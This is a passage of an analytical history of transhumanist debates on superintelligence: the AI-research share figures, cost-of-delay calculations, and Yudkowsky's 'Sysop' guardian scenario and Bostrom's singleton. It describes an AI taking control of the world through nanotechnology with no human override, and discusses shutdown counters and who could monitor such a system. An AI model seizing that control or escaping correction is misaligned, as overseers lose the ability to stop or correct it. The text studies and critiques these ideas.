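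The prediction of an intelligence explosion is harder to judge, because AI has begun to do AI research but has not yet taken it over. In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" means Claude can do most of a task from a general instruction while a human supervises. In more than 90% of the work, Claude did at least large pieces under close direction. It did not work fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured. Huamani (2026) adds in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* that Anthropic did not make clear how close it thought it was to a model that could build its successor alone.

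These figures measure how the work is divided, not how fast it goes. If Claude did its 26% instantly and humans did the rest at their old speed, research would take 74% of the time, making it about 1.35 times as fast. The true speedup could be higher, because Claude also speeds up the work it shares, or lower, because someone has to check what it does. Neither result would show whether k is above 1, which depends on whether each improved model makes the next improvement easier to find. There is some evidence that the models are getting better at the harder parts of research. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports a test of how well Claude chose the next step at difficult moments in real research sessions. Claude matched the human's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

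Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says full recursive self-improvement has not happened and "is not inevitable", but could come sooner than most institutions are ready for. According to The Decoder, the company is least certain whether anyone could keep such a system aligned, because small faults might grow from one model to the next. It also thinks the world should have the option to slow or pause the work. In the *Plan*, Yudkowsky had told his readers to resist any regulation of AI and be ready to evade it if it passed.

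## Ending death, and the argument about the cost of delay

Yudkowsky's simplest reason for haste was that people were dying and a superintelligence could stop it. In the *Singularitarian Principles*, he wrote that 150,000 people died every day and that most of the survivors lived "lives of quiet desperation". He also objected that delay "would condemn many individual humans now living to certain death by old age", and added that all four of his grandparents were alive and he would like them to stay that way.

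He did not turn these remarks into a formal argument, but together they suggest one:

1. About 150,000 people die each day, and death is a great loss to nearly all of them.
2. A friendly superintelligence could prevent almost all such deaths.
3. People can bring its arrival forward or put it off.
4. So each day of delay costs about 150,000 lives.
5. Delay brings no benefit large enough to make up for this.
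6. So people should build a friendly superintelligence as soon as they can.

In step 4, the people who die because of a day's delay are those who die on the last day before the treatments arrive. Most of the people who die tomorrow are beyond help either way, because even a superintelligence would need time to develop and manufacture treatments. The number of deaths is about the same on both days.

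Step 5 is much weaker. If another year of work makes the machine more likely to be friendly, that year also saves lives, and one can compare the number saved with the number lost to the delay.

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom also considered whether to speed up or slow down the development of superintelligence. He expected a superintelligence to offer people an indefinite lifespan, either by reversing ageing or by uploading them, but his case for speed rested on risk. He thought someone would probably build a superintelligence eventually, so humanity would have to face that risk anyway. If superintelligence came before nanotechnology, it could protect people from nanotechnological weapons, but if nanotechnology came first, people would have to survive the risks of both. He concluded that building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible"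 would minimise the overall risk.

The two halves of that phrase can conflict. Suppose a superintelligence built now has a 30% chance of killing everyone, and waiting adds a 10% chance that a nanotechnological war kills everyone first. Building it now gives humanity a 70% chance of survival. Waiting is better if the extra time cuts the danger from superintelligence below about 22%, because a 90% chance of avoiding the war multiplied by a 78% chance of surviving superintelligence is also about 70%. Even if humanity must eventually take the risk of building a superintelligence, that is no reason to take it before the danger falls.

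### What a year's delay costs the living

Suppose that only people alive today count, that they count equally, and that a superintelligence will either save them all from death or kill them all. At 150,000 deaths a day, about 55 million people die in a year, or 0.7% of the 8 billion or so now alive. Cutting the chance of everyone's death by one percentage point would save 80 million people on average. A year's delay that achieved this would save more people than it lost, and the delay would break even at a cut of 0.7 points.

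The exact figure is slightly lower, because some of the people who die during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway. If p is the risk that remains after the delay, the delay is worthwhile when it cuts the risk by more than 0.7 × (1 − p) percentage points.

If the initial risk is only half a percent, no delay can cut it by the 0.7 points needed to justify waiting another year, so people should go ahead. If the risk is 20% and each year's research removes a tenth of what remains, the first year removes two points, which easily justifies waiting. After ten years the risk is about 7% and another year would remove only 0.7 points, so the delay should end. Someone who cares only about people alive today might therefore still favour waiting ten years. Two people with the same values can disagree about whether to wait because they disagree about how large the risk is.

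Other assumptions change the threshold a good deal:

| Assumption changed | Cut in risk that justifies a year's delay |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7 points |
| Superintelligence adds 20 years to each life, not centuries | 0.23 points |
| A 50% chance that other medicine would have prevented the year's deaths | 0.35 points |
| Only the interests of a healthy 20-year-old count | 0.07 points |
| Only the interests of someone with a 10% chance of dying this year count | 10 points |

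The 20-year case assumes that the average person has about 40 years left. Someone who dies during the delay misses 20 extra years, but the average person loses 60 in a catastrophe, so the threshold falls by two thirds. The figure for the 20-year-old comes from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), which puts the yearly death rate of healthy young adults in rich countries at 0.05–0.08%. A very ill person and a healthy student may therefore have opposite interests in whether to delay, which the average of 0.7 does not show.

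The chance that people will live much longer even without superintelligence matters most for long delays. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that ordinary medicine will cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. About as many people would then die during a 50-year delay as die in 5 + 45 ÷ 10 = 9.5 years at present rates, and safety researchers would have the full 50 years to work.

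### How cryonics changes the sum

If cryonics can preserve a dead person's brain until someone is able to repair it, a superintelligence that arrives late can still save that person, so delay causes fewer permanent deaths. If everyone who died went into storage and had a 50% chance of revival, a year's delay would cause half as many permanent deaths, and the threshold would fall to 0.35 points. A catastrophe would also destroy everyone in storage, so cryonicists have more to lose from a reckless launch than the figures for the living show.

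Many early transhumanists had signed up for cryonics or hoped to. They had a strong personal reason to want superintelligence eventually, since Bostrom expected it to make reviving cryonics patients possible. They had less reason than other people to care whether it came in 2030 or 2060, though they needed civilisation and the company storing them to last until then.

Cryonics changes the calculation very little for humanity as a whole, because hardly anyone uses it. In the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom wrote that there was a fair chance that preservation methods had been good enough for decades, but that the social obstacles looked formidable. A commenter argued that the case for gambling on superintelligence is an even better case for cryonics. Both offer a small chance of a very long life to someone who will otherwise die, but a cryonicist does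 not risk anyone else's life. This seems right, and it means that people who find the daily deaths unbearable can campaign for cryonics as well as for faster development of superintelligence.

### The dragon and the defenders of a finite life

The argument also assumes that death in old age is a great loss. The best-known transhumanist defence of that assumption is *The Fable of the Dragon-Tyrant* (Bostrom, 2005), about a kingdom that must send a dragon ten thousand people to eat every day, and eventually a hundred thousand. Everyone gets used to it. The king builds a railway to deliver the victims, and wise men say that the dragon gives life its meaning. When engineers propose a missile to kill the dragon, the king is busy fighting tigers and rattlesnakes. A small boy who wants his grandmother back wins the public over. The missile kills the dragon twelve years later, and the king is distraught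 that they did not start sooner.

The dragon stands for ageing. Bostrom argues that the people in the story plainly ought to kill it. He says ageing is like the dragon in every way that matters morally, so people ought to end ageing too. He wants to extend healthy life, not add years of illness. He writes that at about 70 deaths a minute, finding the cure one year later would mean more deaths than the population of Canada. That rate is about 100,000 deaths a day, fewer than Yudkowsky's 150,000, presumably because it excludes deaths from other causes.

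The story supports research into ageing and does not mention superintelligence. A missile that missed would set the project back about four years, whereas a superintelligence that went wrong might leave nobody to try again. Even with only a four-year setback at stake, the king refuses to launch a week early and orders more checks, although 700,000 people will die in that week. Readers who take the fable as an argument for hurrying tend to forget this scene. The king is probably right, because four more years of the dragon would kill about 146 million people, and the delay would save lives overall if the checks cut the chance of a miss by at least half a percentage point.

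Bostrom has the king's adviser on morality argue the opposing view, in phrases taken mostly word for word from contemporary writers such as the American bioethicist Leon Kass. The adviser calls the finitude of life a blessing and warns that trying to kill the dragon will distract people from living well. As an argument against medicine, this is too broad, because it would also apply to heart surgery, which prolongs life and which few people find debasing.

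Defenders of a finite life have better arguments than the adviser's. A deadline may help people choose what matters to them, and a life of a thousand years might become tedious. If the old never died, the young might wait centuries for their turn at anything important, and a dictator might rule forever. These are serious problems, but they seem to justify a right to die and limits on holding office, not the involuntary deaths of tens of millions of people a year. They also cast doubt on the assumption that a person's tenth century would be worth as much as their first.

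The 2026 paper discusses a milder view, that a life is complete at about seventy, so dying at thirty is a tragedy but living past seventy adds little. The old then gain little from haste and the young risk losing decades, so the best delay becomes much longer. Bostrom replies that extra years look unattractive now because old people are often ill and lonely, and that a cure for ageing would change this. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The reply is convincing for people in their eighties, but the study can't show whether people would still want more life after several centuries.

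### When future people count

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, began by making the case for haste look far stronger than Yudkowsky had. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10<sup>13</sup> stars. An advanced civilisation might use the energy of each star to perform 10<sup>42</sup> computing operations a second, while a human brain performs perhaps 10<sup>17</sup>. The supercluster could therefore support 10<sup>13</sup> × 10<sup>42</sup> ÷ 10<sup>17</sup> = 10<sup>38</sup> simulated people at once. If each lived for about a century, every century's delay in settling the supercluster would lose 10<sup>38</sup> lives, or about 10<sup>29</sup> a second. For readers who doubt that a computer could contain a person, Bostrom also gave an estimate based on ten billion biological humans around each star, in which delay would still lose more than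 ten trillion lives a second.

But extinction would lose all these lives, whereas delay loses only the first few. If the galaxies remain usable for a billion years, a year's delay loses a billionth of the future. Cutting the chance of losing all of it by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of 1% of that time, or ten million years. Bostrom put the acceptable delay at over ten million years because galaxies last for billions of years. He concluded that utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible regardless of who has it, should care far more about minimising existential risk than about avoiding delay. Existential risk is the risk of extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential.

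By the earlier calculation, a year's delay is now worthwhile if it cuts the risk by a ten-millionth of a percentage point, about one seven-millionth of the 0.7 points needed when only living people are counted. This conclusion became much better known than the argument for haste, and the meaning of the paper's title shifted as a result. According to *Astronomical waste*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible, writers now often use the phrase for the loss extinction would cause, although Bostrom meant the loss caused by delay.

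The conclusion requires that future lives be worth living, that a happy life count for just as much however many others exist, and that people not discount the distant future heavily. It also requires that waiting be otherwise safe. If war, engineered diseases and other dangers have a 0.1% chance of destroying humanity each year, a year's delay must cut the risk from AI by about 0.1 percentage points to be worthwhile. This threshold is a seventh of the one that applies when only living people count, rather than a seven-millionth of it. Disagreement about the moral status of future people may therefore matter less in practice than Bostrom's enormous numbers imply, and estimates of the other dangers may matter more.

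*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) weighed these background dangers against the danger of launching a superintelligence. Binder was surprised at how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. People who cared only about their own survival should accept even more risk, so better safety techniques might tempt selfish developers to launch sooner.

### If only existing people matter

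Many people doubt that creating extra happy people does any good. On a person-affecting view, the only people who matter morally are those who exist now and those who will exist whatever anyone decides. A decision as large as when to build a superintelligence would change who meets whom and when they have children, and so which people are born. The second group therefore includes almost no one born long after the decision. As Bostrom noted, the people who matter on this view are mainly those alive now.

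He considered two cases for such a view in 2003. If nobody now alive will live long enough to benefit from the settlement of space, each person would lose about 40 years of life to extinction. That would be terrible, but comparable to the harm that poverty and disease do. If there is even a 1% chance that some of them will live long enough, they might gain billions of years of improved life. They would need the technology to arrive before they died, so someone who cared about them would have to weigh the danger of old age against the danger of a catastrophe. The 2003 paper is best known for arguing against speed, but it already contained the case for speed that surprised many of Bostrom's readers in 2026.

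Non-utilitarians can reject both sums. They may say that people who are never born have no complaint, so the vast number of possible lives creates no duty. They may also distinguish killing from failing to save. Nobody kills most of the 150,000 people who die each day, but a company that launches a machine with a 10% chance of killing everyone imposes that risk on billions of people who never agreed to it. Similarly, a surgeon may not operate on a competent adult who refuses, however good the odds are. This objection would still allow superintelligence if people agreed to it, which they might once the risk was low enough. But it suggests that 0.7 points is the wrong kind of standard, because a sum of lives leaves out who consented.

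### Bostrom on the best time to launch

In 2026 Bostrom worked out the person-affecting case in detail. He now put the number of deaths at 170,000 a day. He compared building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, rather than to Russian roulette, as some critics had.

His simplest calculation compares launching immediately with never launching. The average person has about 40 years left without superintelligence. With it, everyone might permanently face the death rate of a healthy young adult, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, which means x must be below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, x would have to be below 33%.

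The 97% figure attracted a lot of attention, but a patient who should have an operation at some point need not have it today. Bostrom's next model therefore asks how long to wait. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before launch, m₁ the rate afterwards, p the risk of catastrophe if people launched now, and r the rate at which research reduces it. The best delay in years is

(1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

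or no delay at all if this is negative. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by a tenth each year, the answer is about eight months.

This answer depends heavily on m₀. Bostrom sets it at 2.5% a year, because a constant rate of 2.5% gives people 40 more years on average. But most people alive now are fairly young, and only about 0.7% of them die each year. With 0.7% in the formula, the best delay is about twelve years instead of eight months. Twelve is somewhat too long, because people's death rate would rise as they aged during the wait, but about ten is reasonable, as in the simpler sum above. For a moderately dangerous machine, then, the model's very short optimal delay results largely from a death rate that is too high for the next few years.

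Bostrom then allows for caution, since few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them at once. This lengthens the best delay. Discounting future years also lengthens it, unless life after the launch would be much better than life now, in which case impatient people would want the launch sooner. Giving extra weight to the worst off shortens it, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and can't wait as long.

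Bostrom's most useful refinement is about when to pause. Before a sufficiently capable system exists, safety researchers have to work on weaker ones and guess what will carry over. Once it exists, they can test the system itself and use its abilities to help them. Bostrom expects rapid progress for the first months and diminishing returns later, so he favours developing the system quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it widely. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". This conclusion depends less on m₀ and more on his guess about when safety research is most productive, and on whether companies in a race would really pause before deployment. When he tried a version in which deaths nearly stop at the start of the pause, the best pauses became longer, but not dramatically so.

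He also lists ways a pause could backfire. Governments might exempt military projects, less careful developers might catch up, or a temporary pause might become a permanent ban. He says his models do not by themselves support any particular policy.

### The replies

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected on LessWrong that people want things that years of healthy life do not measure, such as for their children to be happy and for the world not to end. He also predicted that people would cite the paper as general support for acceleration and forget its qualifications. Some evidence for this came soon after, when Clark (2026), one of Anthropic's founders, summarised the paper in his newsletter, *Import AI 445*, under the heading "Superintelligence could save and extend lives, so we should go for it". Clark did mention that slowing down might make sense at the very end.

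Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called the person-affecting standpoint sociopathic as a basis for public decisions. He argued that it would have told every earlier generation to stake humanity's survival on a tiny chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that he did not endorse the standpoint as a complete ethics, and that it is normal in philosophy to isolate one moral view to see what follows from it. He had done the same for a different view in *Astronomical Waste*. He also thought governments act more as if they care about present citizens than about all possible future people.

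That last claim is fair, but caring less about future people is very different from not caring about them at all. Another reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* tested how much the difference matters. In Bostrom's example with the eight-month delay, people can expect about 1,120 more years of life. If they gave up 10% of this for the sake of all future generations, they could wait eleven years before launching and still expect about 1,008 years. Accepting that exchange would not take extraordinary unselfishness, so the paper's results are a poor guide to what somewhat unselfish people should want.

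A defender of Bostrom's approach replied that people's spending and small families show that they care mainly about themselves and their living relatives. The defender also cited a survey in which people, asked directly, did not regard human extinction as uniquely bad. This is a reasonable warning against assuming that the public shares the values of *Astronomical Waste*. But living relatives include children, who have the most to lose from an early catastrophe.

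Other readers questioned which outcomes Bostrom considered. His main calculations include long life for everyone and death for everyone, but a few powerful people might control the machine and keep the long lives for themselves. The commenter cousin_it feared that they might treat everyone else so badly that death would be preferable. If one failure in ten were as bad as 1,400 good years are good, the 97% threshold would fall to about 88%. Such outcomes would therefore have to be fairly common or extremely bad to change the result of the comparison with never launching, but the possibility of them adds to the value of waiting until someone can rule them out.

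The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström made the strongest moral objection in *Full speed ahead!*, where he pointed out that Bostrom's paper contains nothing about consent. He thought that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but that a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk. He doubted that ordinary people would accept even a 1% chance of everyone's death in exchange for a thousand years of life. Bostrom had already replied to a similar point from Kulveit, saying that an analysis of the odds can help people choose, whoever makes the final decision. That reply answers the charge that Bostrom ignores people's wishes, but not Häggström's complaint that a handful of companies are preparing to take the risk without asking.

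### What AI had done for medicine by late 2026

If AI too weak to threaten anyone could slow ageing, people would not have to choose between their own lives and the safety of the species. Bostrom agrees that effective treatments for ageing would justify a longer wait. But he does not expect systems short of superintelligence to reduce deaths much at first, because new medicines must pass long clinical trials and then reach people around the world.

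The record so far supports his view. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, and has tested it in patients in a Phase 2a trial, a fairly small and early test of whether a drug works. Before doctors can prescribe it widely, it must also pass Phase 3, the large-scale testing that normally comes before approval and usually takes years.

Rentosertib treats one disease, and even if it worked perfectly, it would prevent only a small share of the world's 55 million deaths a year. A treatment for ageing itself would probably take longer to test, since researchers would have to follow people for years to see whether they aged more slowly. A superintelligence might design such a treatment in an afternoon, but unless it could also predict the results without a trial, testing would still take years.

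## The Sysop Scenario: a superintelligence as guardian of everyone

In Yudkowsky's Sysop Scenario, a friendly superintelligence would act as an operating system for the physical world and prevent anyone from harming anyone else. ("Sysop" is short for "system operator", the person who runs a shared computer and decides what its users may do.) Even if a superintelligence cured every disease, people would still be in danger from one another. Transhumanists who hoped to live for centuries also expected their neighbours to own machines that could build weapons atom by atom. Yudkowsky was defending the scenario on the Extropians list by March 2000, and in December 2001 he told the list that he had given up on it.

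### Active shields and nanarchy

Drexler had faced the same problem in 1986 in *Engines Of Creation*. He expected dangerous replicators, machines that copy themselves, to be much easier to design than any defence against them, just as a bacterium is simpler than an immune system. He suggested that the leading democracies could gain time by handing out machines that made only harmless products and by letting engineers experiment inside tiny sealed laboratories that would burn their contents if anyone broke in. But he expected others to eventually develop the technology independently. He thought that only policing on a totalitarian scale could stop them for good, and that such policing by a modern government would be about as dangerous as the replicators.

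Drexler proposed "active shields", automatic defences that would attack dangerous replicators as white blood cells attack bacteria. The shields were supposed to protect people without threatening anyone. His example was a missile defence in space that could fire only at a mass launch, whichever side had launched it. No general would command it from day to day, so its builders could not use it for a blockade or an attack. Drexler wanted institutions with strong checks and balances to manage such defences, and AI systems to check one another.

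Members of the Extropians list mostly preferred shields to bans. Grant (1997), in *POLITICS*, told Bostrom that banning a technology by force gives people a false sense of security, and that he would rather have many layers of shields. Later that year Bostrom asked whether anyone had studied if shields would work. Sandberg had said he would invest in several shields and make his own slightly different from everybody else's, presumably so that an attacker who found one weakness could not defeat them all.

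*Nanarchy*, an entry in the collaborative science-fiction project Orion's Arm, defines nanarchy as automatic government and law enforcement by tiny machines or robots that no human controls. The machines also stop anyone from overthrowing or reprogramming them except through permitted channels. The Sysop would do the same job, but as a mind that understood the rules it enforced.

### How the Sysop would work

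Yudkowsky gave his fullest account in his 2001 treatise on Friendly AI. He expected events to go roughly like this:

1. A friendly AI becomes far more intelligent than any human and finds the quickest route to nanotechnology. It might work out how proteins fold, for example, and use commercial laboratories to make the proteins it needs.
2. It builds a Sysop or turns itself into one.
3. The Sysop spreads microscopic machines over the Earth.
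4. It offers everyone a choice between uploading, with an equal share of the solar system, and staying on Earth, perhaps only for long enough to think about it.

If the solar system's matter, excluding the sun, were divided equally among the six billion people then alive, each would get about 4 × 10<sup>17</sup> kilograms, the mass of a rocky asteroid some 70 kilometres across. Uploads could copy themselves quickly, and each copy's share might soon be almost nothing. Yudkowsky suggested that anyone who created a new citizen would have to give it enough matter and computing power to live on.

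People would control their share through an API, a set of commands that programs use to make requests of an operating system. The Sysop would carry out any command that did not harm someone without their consent. Yudkowsky imagined a person who hated the idea of interference and never noticed the Sysop until he tried to turn his property into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house and got an error message.

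The rule would also protect minds that people created. In March 2001 a list member, Justin Corwin, asked whether he could simulate roughly human-level minds, let most of them get hurt and then delete them. Yudkowsky replied that such minds would be citizens, so Corwin would have to run a coarser simulation that contained no people. Corwin also asked why he couldn't leave. Yudkowsky answered that Corwin's starship would be made of matter the Sysop already controlled, and that its tools would produce more of that matter. People who kept their biological bodies could probably keep those bodies free of Sysop-controlled matter.

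### The argument for a single guardian

Yudkowsky spread his reasoning over several messages and the treatise. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Among posthumans, attackers will probably have the advantage over defenders.
2. If many independent powers exist, one of them will sooner or later attack the rest.
3. No human or upload can safely hold a monopoly of force, because evolution made humans prone to abuse power.
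4. A designed mind need not have this tendency.
5. So people should build one designed mind to hold the monopoly, before anyone else acquires it.

Yudkowsky was surest of the first premise in March 2000, when he told den Otter that an absolute advantage for defenders was extremely unlikely. By 2001 he thought either side might have the advantage, but he had found a reason to want a guardian even if defenders had it. In Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, uploaded people live in separate computer cities. Yudkowsky pointed out that if nobody could break into such a city, its rulers could torture trillions of people and no one could rescue them. This is a good reason to want someone who can intervene, but it does not show that the guardian must be a single, permanent power.

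To support the second premise, he compared creating superintelligences to drawing cards from a deck until an ace turns up. If each superintelligence has a 1% chance of being an aggressor, the chance that at least one of a hundred is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 63%. Creating a single guardian means drawing only one card. But one aggressor is fatal only if it can defeat all the others together. If the peaceful ones arrived first and formed an alliance, they might contain it.

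On 14 March 2000 Yudkowsky compared the odds of the two options in a reply to a member who wrote as sayke. If a thousand people uploaded themselves and fought until one remained, each would have a 0.1% chance of survival. He thought a Sysop might have a 30% chance of working. A few days later he told den Otter that the right action was therefore the same for selfish people and altruists. Den Otter asked how he had arrived at the figures.

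The 0.1% figure assumes that the thousand never find a way to live together. If *q* is the probability that they do, each person's chance of survival is *q* + (1 − *q*)/1,000, which exceeds 30% once *q* is above about 30%. Yudkowsky in effect set *q* at zero. He argued that sensible uploads would want a peace treaty and need a Sysop to enforce it, since they could not trust one another. He also thought that the first person able to rewrite their own mind would build a Sysop at once, to stop anyone else from building one. That is plausible if no treaty could work without a Sysop, but he never showed that this was so.

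The fourth premise is true but less reassuring than Yudkowsky wanted. He wrote that an all-knowing AI was no more likely to become corrupt than a robot was to lust after women. But an AI with no appetite for power might still seek it as a means to a goal that its designers had described badly. He estimated that the Sysop had a 70% chance of failing, so most of the danger must have come from such mistakes.

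### Why libertarians found it hard to accept

The Sysop would have met a long-standing libertarian demand by preventing anyone from using force against people who had not consented, while leaving everyone free to do everything else. Yudkowsky thought transhumanists distrusted government because of human governments' bad record, which he considered no reason to distrust a nonhuman mind.

The drawback was that a single power would watch everything, could not be voted out, and would leave nobody anywhere to escape to. More had warned people not to rely on this sort of external force. Yudkowsky's childhood had taught him to distrust well-meaning guardians, but he expected this one to understand people perfectly. People would have to take that on trust before the Sysop could demonstrate it.

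In *Sysop vs. Liberty*, Worley (2001) objected on the grounds of property rights. If his machines turned matter into a computer, he did not see why anything else should decide what he could run on it. He thought anarchy produces the best results, and that the usual objection, that people are too stupid and slow to make it work, would not apply to superintelligences. He would rather live free and risk destruction than live safely in a cage, but that risk would also fall on everyone else, including people who preferred safety.

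A poster called Reason saw a contradiction in the idea of a libertarian society. Reason argued that people in such a society must be free to join together and abolish it, so either it can fall or somebody has to coerce them. Atkins, who had helped to start the Singularity Institute, answered on 3 August 2001 that the only coercion in the Sysop Scenario came from people who tried to coerce others, and that people could still get rid of the Sysop by convincing it that this would be the friendliest thing to do. Reason's paradox applies to every country with laws, since each forbids some attempts to overthrow them. The Sysop differs in that it would be the only judge of any appeal against its own rule.

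### Who monitors the Sysop?

On 13 March 2000 den Otter raised the objection that has lasted best, that nobody would be strong enough to stop the Sysop if a flaw in its design eventually made it dangerous. "Who monitors the Sysop?" he asked. He also imagined a government proposing to implant everyone with a chip that would monitor their behaviour and correct it whenever they meant to hurt someone. The Extropians would be furious, he argued, and he asked why greater intelligence made the same thing acceptable.

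Yudkowsky replied that people would be safe forever if the Sysop did not turn against them in the first few hours. His reason for leaving out a programmer override, public anxiety, was a poor one. His premises support a better reason, which is that whoever held the override would have the monopoly of force he thought no human could be trusted with. A switch that could only turn the Sysop off, and that several people who distrusted one another had to press together, would reduce this danger but not remove it.

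By 2001 he wanted more supervision than this exchange suggests, at least while the AI was growing. In the treatise he proposed counting the improvements the AI made to itself while nobody was checking. At 50,000 improvements, about fifty ordinary days' worth, the AI would stop improving and call its programmers. At 51,000 it would save its state and shut down, and at 51,050 a separate program would shut it down anyway. He expected a more mature AI to cooperate only if it understood the reasons for stopping. The counter was a sensible precaution, but it did not address den Otter's question about a Sysop already in charge.

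The argument continued on 26 March, when Yudkowsky told den Otter to think of the Sysop as an operating system, not an enemy. Den Otter replied that he used Windows 95 and knew an operating system could be both. Yudkowsky also warned that den Otter might go mad while upgrading his own mind. Some people with damage to the right side of the brain cannot move their left arm but angrily deny that it is paralysed, and an upload might suffer something similar without knowing. That risk weakens den Otter's case for relying on himself, but not his case for having somebody watch the Sysop.

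Den Otter would have accepted a temporary Sysop in an emergency, one that would bring everyone to about the same level of ability and then shut itself down. If attackers have the advantage over defenders, this only postpones war until the shutdown. But the shutdown also limits how long a mistake can last, which makes the compromise more attractive than Yudkowsky acknowledged.

### Sandberg's objections

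Sandberg made the most searching criticism on 3 August 2001, after Atkins asked the list what stable future there could be "if not Sysop or total death". Sandberg compared the Sysop to an enlightened despot, who fails because no ruler can know what everybody wants. He argued that an AI that did know would have to process about as much information as all of society. As society grew more complex, the AI would have to as well, so it would either restrict growth or use most of society's resources to monitor society.

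This resembles the argument about market prices that More had used against central planning. Atkins replied that the Sysop would be more like the American constitution, which rules some things out without directing what people build on top of it. The Sysop would only need to be as intelligent as the cleverest being it protected, and it could store its analysis of anything new for later use.

Atkins was right that enforcing one rule takes less knowledge than planning an economy. If the Sysop needs one unit of computing for every hundred it watches, it uses about 1% of the total however large society grows. The computing it needs rises faster if it also has to check how people's inventions might combine. A thousand inventions make 499,500 pairs, and a million make about 500 billion. Stored results would not help much with new inventions, and Atkins had told Reason the same day that posthuman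 minds would keep inventing things that others could not defend against. A later LessWrong commenter, Goetz, guessed that a Sysop might use 70–90% of the computing matter in the accessible universe, partly because it would destroy any AI that came close to rivalling it. The figure is speculative, but the worry about rivals has some basis, since Yudkowsky had told den Otter that the Sysop must always stay more intelligent than den Otter was. People could therefore grow only if the Sysop grew faster.

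Sandberg also thought that some threats were undecidable, so that no finite computation could determine whether they were dangerous. Computer scientists have known since 1936 that no procedure can determine for every program whether it will ever stop, and the same is true of most other questions about what programs will do. Atkins proposed that the Sysop simulate anything unfamiliar to see what it did. But a simulation can show only that a program has been harmless so far, and if the program contained people and tortured them, simulating it would torture them too.

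The Sysop could instead allow only programs that it could prove safe. Sandberg foresaw this and objected that it would limit people to a small part of what was possible. How much that matters depends on how many worthwhile things are hard to check. People accept a similar restriction when engineers build only bridges whose strength they can calculate, even though far more designs might stand. Undecidability therefore prevents the Sysop from guaranteeing perfect safety while allowing complete freedom, but the Sysop could still be a useful guardian.

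Sandberg's alternative was a society that never settled down, in which disasters happened and countermeasures emerged. He called this a self-organised critical state, a term from physics whose standard example is a sandpile. Grains falling on the pile cause mostly small slides, a few large ones, and occasionally one that carries away most of the pile. The difficulty with this model is that humanity would have to survive even the largest disasters. Sandberg's best answer was that people free to spread out would not all be in the same place when the worst disaster came, whereas everyone might die if a Sysop met a threat it couldn't handle. Atkins said the Sysop would warn people, but a warning would help only if they had somewhere to go.

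### The Sysop becomes a Transition Guide

Sandberg had warned that critics could use the scenario to portray transhumanists as mad scientists who wanted a computer to rule the world. Atkins told him that the Singularity Institute had removed nearly all references to the Sysop from its website months earlier and that the new term was "Transition Guide".

The change was partly public relations, but the terms also had different meanings. In the treatise, a Transition Guide is a friendly AI with enough power to take humanity through the singularity, and it decides whether people need a Sysop. Yudkowsky predicted it would decide that they did. He had explained in March 2001 that nobody would program the Sysop arrangement into a friendly AI, so the AI could abandon it if it proved harmful.

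The new name did not end the quarrel. In December 2001 Robert Bradbury, a list member, complained of overlords who might or might not grant people favours. Yudkowsky answered in capital letters that the scenario had nothing to do with the singularity, the Institute or Friendly AI, and wrote "Consider the Sysop Scenario junked." He blamed an instinct to see any powerful mind as a tribal chief. He thought a superintelligence with no wish to interfere would be as safe as a law of physics such as gravity, which nobody worries will change.

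But when people worried that the arrangement might turn out badly, Yudkowsky had offered as a safeguard that the Sysop would be able to change its mind, so he could not also claim that it was as fixed as gravity. The instinct also did not explain Sandberg's objections, which were about information and would apply to even the kindest ruler. Worley's version of the idea, the "Unix Scenario", avoided the problem of a changeable mind by making the lowest level of control an unconscious process. Yudkowsky thought people would find this less alarming, but also thought it less plausible.

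In the same message he insisted that the Sysop was "a *prediction*, not a *decision*", because the choice would belong to the first friendly superintelligence. This doesn't relieve the builders of much responsibility, because anyone who switches on a machine expecting it to take control of the solar system has decided to let it do so.

The discussion also showed how little agreement there was about the guardian's purpose. Atkins told the SL4 list that the purpose was to create the most perfect universe possible, and that the Sysop would be worth having even if it prevented only 10% of bad things. Jeff Bone replied on 7 December that people might never agree on what "most perfect" meant. He added that Americans were already losing civil liberties because of fear after the attacks of September 2001. Bone's point about perfection was a good one, and Atkins's 10% threshold was too low, since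 few people would hand over all power for so small an improvement. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) revised his account of what a friendly AI should aim at, making the aim depend on what humanity would want.

### Bostrom's singleton

Bostrom used a more neutral name for the general idea, "singleton". A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own position and to control the most important features of its territory. It could be a superintelligence, a world dictatorship or a democratic world government. The definition separates the question of whether the world needs an authority at the top from the question of whether that authority should be a machine, which the Extropians had tended to mix up.

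His argument for having one was about evolution as well as war. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) considers a future of minds that can copy and edit themselves. Those that devote everything to gaining resources and making copies will outnumber those that spend time on friendship, art or play. If consciousness is an inefficient way to get work done, it may disappear too. No one can opt out without falling behind. Only an authority above all the competitors could change the rules so that such things survived. Bostrom told the SL4 list that he had left the essay half-written since 2001, the year of the quarrel over the Sysop.

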